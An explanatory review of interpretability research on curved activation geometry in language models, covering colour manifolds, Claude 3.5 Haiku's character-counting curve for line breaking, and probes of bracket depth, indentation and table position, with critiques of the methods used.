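*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found a curved surface for colour in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that generates text. The study used about 900 colours written as hex codes, which are RGB codes in base 16. For example, #FF8000, an orange, has two digits each for the amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers put each code into the prompt "The hex code ⟨code⟩ is for the color" and took the activation at the last token in layer 19. In a PCA plot, the colours lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along it.

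This surface has intrinsic dimension two, whereas the loop in OpenAI's model has dimension one. The difference may come from the colours sampled rather than the models, because the Llama sample included light and dark colours, while the filter in the earlier study had removed part of that variation. It is less clear how the surface represents saturation (how vivid or greyish a colour is), since people need three coordinates to tell colours apart and a surface has only two. The paper identifies the paraboloid from a plot, so some of the colours may lie off it. Comparing candidate shapes on held-out colours, which the method of Tiblias and colleagues allows, could settle whether they do.

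Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that one-dimensional features are enough to produce shapes like these. In their theory, a model builds its representations from many such features, and a curve appears when some of them tend to be active together. They tested this on Google's gemini-embedding-2 with an SAE of 131,072 features. From the features that were active on hex codes, they picked eight that seemed to respond to colour. They then ran PCA on the strengths of only those eight features across 374 colours, and recovered the colour manifold that PCA had shown in the full 3,072-dimensional vectors.

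The calculation used the strengths of the features and ignored their directions, so the shape had to come from overlaps in activity rather than from similar directions for similar colours. For example, if a turquoise activates both a "green" feature and a "blue" one, it will land between green and blue, whichever way the two features point.

This shows that eight one-dimensional features are enough to rebuild the shape, but not that the model uses eight separate features. Engels and colleagues found that a large enough SAE spreads its features around even a single circle, so one would expect overlapping features whether the model stores one circular feature or several simple ones. Peng and colleagues also chose the eight features and the range of colours by inspecting the data, so the plots illustrate their theory more than they test it.

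### What the prompts contribute

The studies differ in what they asked the models to read, which makes their shapes hard to compare.

| Study | Model | Text given to the model | Colours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | BERT and two similar models | Single-word names in short templates | 18 common terms | Modest match with human perception |
| Modell and colleagues | text-embedding-large-3 | Names, followed by a question about the colour | Survey names without pale, bright or ambiguous ones | Loop of hues |
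| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* | Llama-3.1-8B | Hex codes in a sentence that calls for a name | About 900 | Paraboloid of hue and lightness |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | Hex codes alone | 374 saturated, fairly bright colours | Manifold rebuilt from eight SAE features |

Words shared between colour names can produce a loop. The XKCD survey includes many compounds, such as "blue green", and a model that did little more than blend the meanings of the two words would place it between blue and green. Enough compounds would link up the whole colour wheel. Modell and colleagues probably increased the share of compounds in their sample by removing indirect names, such as those of fruits and gemstones. The single-word terms in the 2021 study avoid this problem, but their match with human perception was modest and did not extend to the order within groups. A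 loop made only of single-word names would be more convincing.

Hex codes contain no colour words, but they do contain the colour's red, green and blue values. A model that represented only these three numbers would have something like an RGB cube, in which the saturated colours would form a ring. The eight SAE features chosen in the Gemini experiment did not include the five that were active on the most codes, and the researchers did not choose features that responded to patterns in the code itself. The eight do seem to represent colour, because they respond most strongly to texts and paintings that match in colour, and the texts are in several languages. For Llama, the bowl shape is some evidence that the model does not merely copy the three numbers, because a copy would fill a solid block rather than a surface.

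Because the templates hold everything except colour constant, colour will dominate a PCA plot even if it is a minor part of the activations in ordinary text. The wording can also make colour necessary for predicting the next word. The Llama prompt stops just before the colour's name, so the activation at that point has to help predict that name. Codes for which the model predicts the same name will then lie close together, and codes on the border between two names will fall in between. The paraboloid may therefore partly show which names the model is about to output, rather than how it represents colour when a text mentions a red car in passing.

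### Whether the model uses the shape

The plots from the two embedding models involve no intervention, so they can't show whether anything uses the colour manifold. For Llama, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports steering by hue, from the centre of one bin of colours to the next. The researchers tracked the probabilities of seven words, from "red" to "purple". They report that the model's outputs changed smoothly and predictably along such paths, but give no effect sizes for colour.

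This is evidence that Llama uses the information in this region of its activations to name colours, but weaker evidence that the curved shape matters. The activation came from just before the model produced the name, so moving it towards the average for green codes should make "green" more likely under almost any layout. The path also followed only hue, so it did not test the role of lightness, and a sweep from the first bin to the last does not cross the gap between purple and red, where the circle closes. A straight path through the inside of the bowl would be the natural comparison. If the shape matters, the curved path should make "yellow" or "orange" likely halfway between red and green, while the straight path should produce something less orderly.

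## October 2025: how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, counts the characters since the last line break. They followed the count from the lengths of single tokens to the decision to end a line. This showed how the model builds a curved representation and what its later layers do with it, which the colour studies did not trace. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguishes the study from work that only identifies a curved shape, because the study also examines what the model computes with the curve.

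### The line-breaking task

Source code, emails, chat logs and court rulings often have a maximum line width, with a line break wherever the next word would exceed it. A model that learns to predict such text must also predict the breaks. To do this, it needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum width and the length of the next word, but its input doesn't include any of these directly. The model receives each token as an ID number, which doesn't indicate how many characters the token contains. Earlier lines only put bounds on the maximum width, because the last word of each line fit and the first word of the next line would not have.

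The paper repeatedly uses one prompt, a short passage with lines limited to 50 characters, about engineers who choose the element with atomic number 13. The text stops after "also called", 42 characters into a line. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. In a companion prompt, the atomic number is 50, and the next word, "tin", fits easily.

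To test Haiku systematically, the researchers removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, always breaking at the last word boundary within the limit. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### Six dimensions for one number

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, but it captures only one direction of the representation. To see the rest, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens at each count from 1 to 150, then ran PCA on the 150 means. The first six components captured 95 percent of the variance. The means lie on a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated shape in the next three. The curve has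 an intrinsic dimension of one and an ambient dimension of about six. As with the parabola, the probe succeeds because one projection of the curve rises steadily with the count.

The curve of mean activations is neater than the individual activations. Probes trained to identify the exact count at a single token were typically off by about five characters.

They also examined the count using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns a shared dictionary for several layers, in this case with ten million features. On the aluminum prompt, two features active at the word "called" seemed to respond to counts of 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The researchers then searched for other features whose average strength varied smoothly with the count, and ended up with ten. Their tuning curves overlap, so about two features are active at most counts, and together they cover the whole range. Activations rebuilt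 from these ten features alone trace almost the same curve as the originals, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

The paper compares the features to place cells, neurons in a mammal's brain that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. On a straight track, each place cell fires along one stretch, and neighbouring stretches overlap. The features' tuning curves also widen as the count grows, and biologists have found a similar widening in how brains represent numbers. The researchers call these analogies suggestive but imperfect. One difference is that place cells are individual neurons, whereas crosscoder features are directions found by a separate training process. Engels and colleagues' experiment with an artificial circle showed that such training can tile a curve with features even when the data contain no separate pieces.

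However, crosscoders of three different sizes produced very similar tuning curves, including the widening. If the tiling were arbitrary, a larger dictionary should cut the curve into more and narrower pieces. The researchers suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the pattern. They did find some splitting of another kind, in which three features cover the same stretch, from about 20 to 45 characters. One responds at all line widths, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly when the limit is close.

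### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the count subspace, the researchers set the activation's components within it to zero at one early layer. As a control, they did the same to random subspaces of equal size. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Such results can be hard to interpret because a subspace may also carry unrelated features in superposition. The researchers consider this less of a problem here because the count is present at nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features.

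A finer experiment changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. If *a* is the original activation and μ*_c* the value mean for count *c*, the edited activation is

*a* − μ₄₂ + μ*_c*.

The researchers substituted a range of values for the count *c*, editing three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens. They set the count at the earlier token six lower than at the later one to keep the two consistent. Whether the model broke the line depended on the substituted count, even when they edited only the six-dimensional subspace.

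Both experiments are good evidence that the model gets the count from this subspace. They are weaker evidence about the curvature, because each substitution replaces one point on the curve with another, and the same test would work if the counts lay on a straight line. The evidence on curvature comes from how attention heads transform the representation.

### Why the curve ripples

Neighbouring counts have similar vectors. As two counts move apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors falls below zero, then rises above it again at still greater distances. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a term from signal processing for the oscillations that follow a sharp peak. They found it in the value means, the probes' weight vectors and the directions of the crosscoder features.

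A small example with eight points on a circle shows how ringing can arise. Suppose each point should have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the other five. Vectors with exactly these similarities exist, but they take up seven dimensions. To find the best approximation in five, one writes the desired similarities as an 8-by-8 matrix and computes its eigenvectors, the patterns that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalues, the scaling factors. Each row of this matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, so the eigenvectors are waves around the circle. The wave that completes *k* cycles has the eigenvalue

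λ*_k* = 1 + cos(π*k*/4), for *k* = 0, 1, …, 7.

Frequencies *k* and 8 − *k* are the sine and cosine versions of the same wave, so most eigenvalues come in pairs. In descending order they are 2, then 1.71 twice, 1 twice, 0.29 twice, and 0. The best five-dimensional version keeps the five largest, which belong to the constant pattern and the waves with one and two cycles. The similarity between points *d* steps apart is then

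*s*(*d*) = [2 + 3.41 cos(π*d*/4) + 2 cos(π*d*/2)] / 8.

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best version in five dimensions | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

The similarity dips below zero at three steps and rises again at four. In the full set of waves, the fast waves cancel the slow ones wherever the similarity should be zero. Five dimensions cannot include the three-cycle wave, so the cancellation is incomplete and leaves a ripple. The paper's own version starts from 150 points on a circle, with a narrow peak of similarity around each, and also reduces them to five dimensions. The similarities ripple there too, an effect called ringing, and the points trace a rippling loop when plotted in three dimensions.

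The researchers reproduced the pattern in a simulation. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippling curve, with two rings in their similarities. More dimensions or a narrower zone of attraction produced stronger ripples. In three dimensions, the points formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, similar to Modell and colleagues' plots of colours, dates and years. Ringing also appears in GPT-2's helix of token positions, one of the earliest cases.

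The ripple is therefore the closest fit to the desired pattern of similarities in a limited number of dimensions. The argument does not explain why the model should approximate that pattern or use six dimensions for the count. But it does predict that ringing will grow as the representation becomes more precise, because a narrower peak contains more fast waves. In probes trained after each of the first four layers, the peaks became narrower and the rings higher with depth.

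The helix in the first three principal components is weak evidence by itself, since it could be a phantom oscillation of the kind *From Neurons to Neutrons* describes. The ringing is stronger evidence because it appears in the vectors' cosine similarities, which don't depend on PCA.

Ringing can also be viewed as interference between features in superposition, since ten features in six dimensions must overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed that such overlap can be useful when features tend to be active together. In a small network trained to compress lists of the words in a passage, related words reinforced one another, and their vectors formed clusters and circles that reflected which words occur together. Neighbouring count features are also active together, so overlap between them may help, while the more distant rings are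 unwanted. But Prieto and colleagues distinguish this geometry from that of "value-coding" features, which encode a number because the network uses it in a computation. The character count seems to belong to this second group, since attention heads compute with it.

### Comparing the count with the line width

To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the character count at the current token with the line width, which is available at the newline token ending each earlier line. Dedicated features at that token respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. Their tuning curves tile the range of widths in the same way that the curves of the character-count features tile the range of counts.

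The comparison takes place in attention heads. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one learned matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's activation by another to get a key. The inner product of the query and a key determines how strongly the head attends to that earlier token. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, as they had for character count, and compared the two sets before and after applying these matrices.

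In the residual stream, the representation of each character count is most similar to that of the equal line width, but the cosine similarity reaches only about 0.25, so the two curves lie in largely different directions. After one attention head's matrices transform the representations, the similarity reaches almost 1, and the best match for each count is a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the count is a little below the width. The researchers call such heads boundary heads. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost none of this structure.

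A circle makes it clear why one head can do this for every width. Suppose the model places count *i* at the angle α*i* and width *k* at the angle α*k*. If the head rotates the counts by αε, the inner product is

cos(α(*k* − *i* − ε)),

which is greatest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the head could only rescale and shift them before multiplying. For a given width, its score would then rise or fall steadily as the count grew, with no peak near the limit.

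This trick works only if a single linear map moves every point along the curve by the same amount. The rippling curves from the simulation generally have no such map, but the eight points in five dimensions do. Rotating the one-cycle plane by 45 degrees and the two-cycle plane by 90 degrees moves each point to its neighbour's place. Haiku's count curve is close to this construction. Waves of this kind explain at most 10 percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible, even though evenly spaced waves cannot reproduce the widening at higher counts.

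However, one head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. The first boundary head's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. The model has several such heads, usually in sets of about three, and each set appears to combine heads with different offsets. In the set the researchers examined most closely, one head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head alone moves the activation almost along a line, but the sum of their outputs is a curve in two dimensions, on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced.

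As with the character count, removing this two-dimensional subspace mainly hurt the prediction of line breaks. Substituting other values for the number of characters remaining changed the model's prediction in the aluminum prompt. The researchers liken the associated features to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

This is the best evidence in the study that curvature matters. It draws on the model's weights as well as its activations, and the researchers correctly predicted from the weights that different heads would respond most strongly at different distances from the limit. They also report that after finding one boundary head, they predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature in the output.

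### Deciding whether the next word fits

The boundary heads' output does not take the next word into account. Later features, which the researchers call break predictor features, respond when the likely next word is longer than the remaining space. In their reconstruction of the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature was a break predictor, and its two strongest inputs were a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for the approaching boundary. Other features respond when the next word will just fit, and make a line break less likely.

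Whether the next word fits can be described more simply in geometric terms. At about 90 percent of the model's depth, the researchers averaged activations for every number of characters remaining, *i*, and every next-token length, *j*, from 1 to 15. Both sets of averages were only moderately curved, and they occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. In a simplified picture with *i* on one axis and *j* on the other, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits (*i* ≥ *j*) from the rest, so a weighted sum of the coordinates and a threshold are enough to tell them apart.

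Applied to real text, the boundary from these averages predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen place with a break scores higher than a randomly chosen place without one, so 0.5 is chance. Some of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word, because the labels used the word that actually followed.

The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence for the boundary heads. A clean boundary shows that later layers could make the decision with a linear readout, and the break predictor features suggest something similar, but the paper reports no intervention on the arrangement itself. The researchers also say the full mechanism must be more complicated, since many words consist of several tokens and the model has to account for the whole word's length.

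### How early heads build the curve

The count starts from the lengths of individual tokens. The model assigns each token a vector, and the average vectors for tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters already form a rough circle with an added ripple. Attention heads in the first two layers (0 and 1) turn these lengths into a running total. The MLP layers affect the count only about a quarter as much as the attention heads, so the researchers left them out of this analysis.

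Each important head in layer 0 attends only to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line. Further into the line, it spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. The amount of attention still on the newline therefore indicates how many tokens the line contains. Multiplying that number by about four characters per token gives a rough character count, which the head adjusts if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

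One head attends to the newline for about four tokens. While it does, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and lowers the scores of counts from 30 to 80. After that, its default estimate is about 40 characters. Recent tokens of fewer than four characters shift the estimate towards 10 to 35, and those of five or more shift it above 40. Other heads work the same way but stop attending to the newline at different points in the line.

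In the first three principal components, the output of each layer 0 head lies almost on a straight ray. The sum of these outputs is curved because the heads respond at different points in the line, and each shifts the activation in its own direction. A head can only take weighted averages of its inputs and transform them linearly, so it cannot add much curvature that the inputs lack. The layer 1 heads receive the curve from layer 0, and their outputs are also curved and give a more precise estimate of the count. The five main heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

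Counting characters does not require a curve. The researchers describe a simple design in which one head gives each token in the line a small, fixed share of its attention and adds up the tokens' lengths along a single direction. This produces a straight ray whose length is proportional to the character count. The design works until the tokens have used up all the head's attention, and additional heads could handle longer lines. Haiku's heads use the newline in a similar way, but together they produce a curve, so the curve must be explained by how it benefits the model.

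The model seems to compute the line width by a similar process, with a partly different set of heads. The paper does not establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. The model might use the longest length, or an average weighted toward recent lines.

### The "visual illusions"

If this account of the heads is correct, text that draws their attention away from the newline should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@". This string is a separator in git diffs, which show changes to code, and it can make sense to start counting from there. They inserted it into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, and kept the line lengths the same. The heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the newline, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

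To check whether this was true of every odd insertion, they tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. With the original prompt, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most strings lowered it moderately, and the break usually remained the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of these looked like code or separators, such as "||" and "}}". Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to lower the probability more.

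The effect also appeared when prompts asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. The model tended to choose a line containing "@@", but not when the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line. This is consistent with the model sometimes measuring the line from the "@@" instead of from its start.

The illusions are a useful check on the mechanism because they test the identified heads on inputs outside the dataset used to study them. A model that counted along a straight line with the same heads would presumably make the same mistake, so the illusions don't test whether the representation is curved. Strings that look like code might also cause the mistake by making the model predict a different kind of text, with different line breaks. The correlation with attention makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

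### Rotation and resolution

The researchers give two reasons for the extra dimensions. One is that a boundary head lines up counts with slightly larger widths by rotating the representation, which requires at least two dimensions. This explains how the model's mechanism depends on a curve, but it does not rule out a mechanism without one. A head could copy the width from the newline to the current token as a plain number, and a later layer could subtract the count from it.

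The other reason, which also applies to the flat alternative, is resolution. If neighbouring counts must be at least a distance δ apart for later layers to distinguish them despite noise, then on a straight line count 150 would be at least 149δ from count 1. Either some vectors would have to be very long, or the counts would be too close together. A coiled curve can keep neighbouring counts far enough apart without very long vectors. Normalisation strengthens the case for a coiled curve, as it may for GPT-2's helix.

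The sizes of the different representations are consistent with this. The character count runs to 150 and takes up six dimensions, while the number of characters remaining matters only near the end of a line and takes up two. But the range cannot be the only factor, because T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used lines of the same maximum length and found similar curves in open models mostly in three dimensions, and in later layers. Training models on different ranges of counts, or with different amounts of noise, would test more directly whether the number of dimensions changes as predicted.

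### Other counts, and the limits of the method

The paper's appendix and analysis of the early layers include several further counting variables. The researchers studied most of them in less detail.

| Quantity | Evidence reported |
|---|---|
| Characters in a token | Rough circle with a ripple; features for short, medium and long tokens |
| Line width | Curve similar to the one for character count; features that tile it |
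| Space left unused when a line ended early | Features that tile the range |
| Row number in a table | Features for particular rows; ringing and a baseball-seam curve |
| Column number in a table | Features for particular columns; ringing and a baseball-seam curve |

The unused space at the end of a line helps predict the word after the break. If a line ended ten characters early, the next word should be at least about ten characters long, since a shorter one would have fitted. The researchers found the ringing for tables by training probes for row and column numbers on made-up Markdown tables, where vertical bars separate the columns. They report no interventions for the unused space or the table positions, so it is unclear whether the model uses those representations in the same way.

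All of these quantities are whole-number counts, and the researchers could calculate their correct values for any text, but they first had to know which quantities to calculate. They initially looked for the mechanism with probes and patching, and made little progress. They trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and did not expect to find the width only at newline tokens. Crosscoder features helped them make progress without labels, but at first these looked like dozens of vague "newline" features. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers plotted feature strength against known counts in artificial text.

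The features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation. The features are easier to find, but they break one variable into many interacting pieces, which the researchers call a complexity tax. The curve is simpler to reason about, but building it took them a lot of time and required labelling every token with its value. They caution that this is straightforward for known continuous variables but hard to do properly for concepts with no obvious parametrisation. For example, it is easy to label a token as the 42nd character in a line, but much less clear what numbers to assign to a profession or a style of argument.

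## January to July 2026: nesting depth, indentation and table position

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they turned to open models to find out whether its counting curve also appears elsewhere. *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), a January draft, has a plot for Llama-3.1-8B but only placeholder text for the findings. In February, Sinii and Balagansky published the results of T-Tech's study of the curve in seven open models. By July, other researchers had looked for similar curves for other ordered quantities, such as the nesting depth of brackets.

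### The counting curve in open models

T-Tech took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them all at 150 characters. A model succeeded at the end of a line if its top prediction was any token containing a line break. The score covers only line ends, so predicting a break too early does not lower it.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² (layer) | Variance in first three components |
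|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 (11) | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 (5) | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not given | 0.79 (5) | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 (3) | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 (6) | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 0.49 (18) | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (whole family) | 0.36 (6) | 79% |

The largest GPT-2 has more than three times as many parameters as Pythia-410m but scores 44 percentage points lower, so size alone does not explain these scores. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data, which is plausible because Pythia's data include a lot of source code and email. But the two families also encode token position differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

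The value means formed smooth, ordered curves in the models with good probe scores and a less coherent curve in GPT-2. But a clear curve did not guarantee good line breaking. The two Pythia models had nearly equal probe scores, yet the larger one predicted almost twice as many breaks. Gemma-3-4B belongs to a family that breaks lines well, but its count was hard to read with a linear probe.

None of the open models matched Anthropic's result for Haiku, where a probe reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, and none had its best layer among the first two. About three components captured 95 percent of the variance in most of the open models' curves, half as many as Haiku's needed.

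Part of the difference may come from how the tests set line width. T-Tech wrapped every line at 150 characters, so the number of characters since the last break and the number remaining always add up to 150. A curve for one is also a curve for the other, so the study does not establish which one a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width.

T-Tech's evidence that the curve is a helix is also weaker than it looks. For each count, the researchers computed the angle of the value mean in the plane of the first two components, then checked whether the angle kept turning in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B it did so on 99 percent of steps, by an average of 1.94 degrees, for a total of about 290 degrees over the line of text, which is less than one full turn. A linear fit to the angle had an R² of 0.98 and implied a full turn every 155 characters.

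A parabola would pass the same test. The first two phantom oscillations that PCA finds in smoothly changing data are typically a slow wave and one twice as fast. If *t* runs from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end, and the two waves are equally large, the points are

(cos π*t*, cos 2π*t*),

which lie on the parabola *y* = 2*x*² − 1. Seen from the origin, they turn steadily in one direction through 270 degrees. A straight line fits their angle with an R² of 0.99 and implies a full turn every 170 characters. The angle test therefore shows that the counts are in order along a bent path, but not that the path is a helix. T-Tech reports no check for ringing, which was the better evidence in Haiku.

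### Counting features and their labels

The evidence for tiling is better. T-Tech examined public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, and picked the 20 features in each whose average strength varied most with the count. The peaks of their tuning curves covered almost the whole line. For example, one Llama feature peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma feature near 69. GPT-2's features had less regular tuning curves and responded mostly near the ends of the line.

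Public SAEs often come with automatic labels, which a language model writes after reading texts on which each feature is active. T-Tech found that these labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in counting. A likely reason is that the words on which a "62 characters" feature is active have little in common except their place in the line, which a short excerpt does not show. A researcher searching the labels for counting features would miss many that are obvious when their strength is plotted against character count. Label searches could also miss other curves that nobody has thought to plot.

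### Five ordered quantities in three models

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested whether Haiku's geometry extends to other ordered quantities. They studied Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For nesting depth, they used sequences of mixed brackets, half artificial and half from real code. They took indentation levels from real Python code, and row and column numbers from artificial Markdown tables. For numeric magnitude, they took numbers from web text and labelled each with its power of ten, so that 7 has magnitude 0 and 52,000 has magnitude 4.

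At each layer they trained linear probes on 4,000 tokens and tested them on another 1,000. They then ran PCA on the value means and counted the components needed for 90 percent of the variance.

| Quantity | Values | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 57.3% | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1 |
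| Indentation | 0–5 | 94.3% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 74.6% | 82.1% | 80.3% | 1–4 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0–8 | R² 0.54 | R² 0.55 | R² 0.69 | 4–5 |

Each probe score is the highest that any layer reached on the test tokens. Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column lie on one-dimensional manifolds like Haiku's, with SAE features that tile them, while the other quantities have more complicated representations or no coherent manifold.

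This conclusion confuses intrinsic with ambient dimension, since Haiku's curve is intrinsically one-dimensional but bends through about six dimensions. If a single component accounts for more than 90 percent of the variance, the means for each value either lie close to a straight line or form a cluster with one distant point, and neither is a strongly curved path. Indentation has two or three components, so in this respect it is a better candidate for a curve than bracket depth.

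The paper gives two to three components for indentation in all models, but in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B the share of variance explained by the first component jumps to nearly 100 percent. The paper interprets this jump as a collapse onto a one-dimensional manifold. Another possibility is that a few tokens with extremely large activations, which many transformers produce at the start of a text, pull the mean for one indentation value far from the others.

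### Zero against the rest

In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean activation for bracket depth 0 has its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. This suggests a cluster and one distant point. The paper describes the pattern as a one-dimensional manifold with an outlier, but the outlier may account for most of the apparent manifold.

Suppose the means for depths 1 to 10 each lie one unit from a common centre, in ten mutually perpendicular directions. They are then all equally far from one another and have no order. Place the eleventh mean ten units from the centre, in another perpendicular direction. PCA now assigns 91 percent of the variance to the first component, which only separates the eleventh mean from the other ten. A first component above 90 percent can therefore occur even when depths 1 to 10 have no order at all.

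The small differences between the near-identical means might still follow this order, since cosine similarity is close to 1 whenever activations share a large common part. The simplest check would be to drop depth 0, repeat the PCA on the remaining means, and see whether the depths appear in order on held-out data.

The probes give little reason for confidence, because they reached at least 99 percent accuracy on the training tokens but only 53 to 57 percent on new ones. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes learned which tokens tend to occur at which depths. They compare the test scores with a chance level of 9 percent, which would be right only if all eleven depths were equally common, and in real code they are not. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) labelled 2,000 chunks of Python by bracket count and found only 7 of 16 possible values. Accuracy in that study differed by up to 55 percentage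 points from balanced accuracy, which gives every value equal weight. Without balanced scores, it is hard to tell how much better the bracket probes are than always guessing the most common depth.

The SAE features are more suggestive. In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature responds only at depth 0, one grows steadily with depth, and one peaks at the greatest depth. The second feature in particular indicates that the model represents more than the presence of brackets. But the paper's overall counts don't establish tiling. In one Gemma-2-2B layer, 15 of the top 20 features are selective for brackets, meaning that each feature's peak is more than three times its average. A feature that responds only at depth 0 easily meets this criterion. Establishing tiling would require knowing how the peaks are spread over the eleven depths.

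Four features appear among the top 20 for several quantities in Gemma-2-2B, and all four respond mainly to the value zero. For indentation and table rows, the features generally detect the first value better than later ones.

Numeric magnitude has 10 to 12 selective features out of 20 in the two Gemma models, but none whose strength steadily rises or falls. The tuning curves are also erratic, which is better evidence against tiling than the lack of steady trends, since most features on a tiled curve peak somewhere in the middle. The labels may be partly responsible. These models read numbers one digit at a time, and the first digit of 52,000 doesn't show how many more will follow. If the labelled tokens include early digits, some of the disorder reflects this missing information.

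### What averages hide

An orderly set of value means is weak evidence about individual tokens. If the tokens at each depth scatter independently, the mean of 400 tokens has 20 times less scatter than a single token. Neighbouring means could then be clearly separate while the tokens around them overlap almost completely. The scatter could also be systematic. For example, tokens at depth 3 might form one cluster for function calls and another for lists, with their mean in an empty region between the two.

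PCA on the means can't detect any of this, because averaging discards the variation within each value, a problem Bassi and Tomar acknowledge. A test of whether tokens lie near a curve would need to fit the curve on some tokens, then compare how far new tokens fall from it with the distance between neighbouring values. The high probe scores for table columns do show that individual tokens at different columns are separable. This makes columns a much stronger case than brackets, although separable values need not lie on a curve.

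### Why the ablation is not a test of use

Bassi and Tomar tried to confirm the manifolds by patching. They replaced a token's components along the top three PCA directions with those of a token that had a different value, then measured how much the probe's accuracy fell. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy for table columns fell by 83 percentage points from 94 percent, while patching three random directions had almost no effect. The contrast was similar for brackets, indentation and rows. The result for numeric magnitude in Qwen3-4B was less clear, because patching random directions also lowered accuracy, by about a seventh as much as patching the PCA directions.

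These results show where the information used by the probe is located, but the outcome is close to guaranteed. The researchers chose the directions along which the means for different values differ most, then replaced each token's content along them with that of another value. A working probe should then output the other value. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether the model depends on these directions, because it never measures the model's own predictions.

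Bassi and Tomar claim that the directions are necessary for reading the quantity linearly. Jiang shows that a probe failing after a direction is deleted does not establish this. Suppose an activation stores the same value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate disables that probe, but a new probe trained on (0, *y*) works perfectly. Jiang found the same behaviour in real networks, including a transformer trained to track nesting depth, where a new probe recovered the original accuracy of 100 percent. Bassi and Tomar do not report retraining their probes after patching.

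Jiang's remedy is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then run the model without the subspace those directions span. In two pretrained models that Jiang had fine-tuned, this lowered accuracy by 71 and 89 percent in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3 percent. However, Jiang's models had to output quantities such as the current depth, so their reliance on those quantities is unsurprising.

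A model that only has to close brackets correctly may use depth less directly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets of 20 to 40 types, where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. In the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated at 0.67 with the true values, but removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about 1 point.

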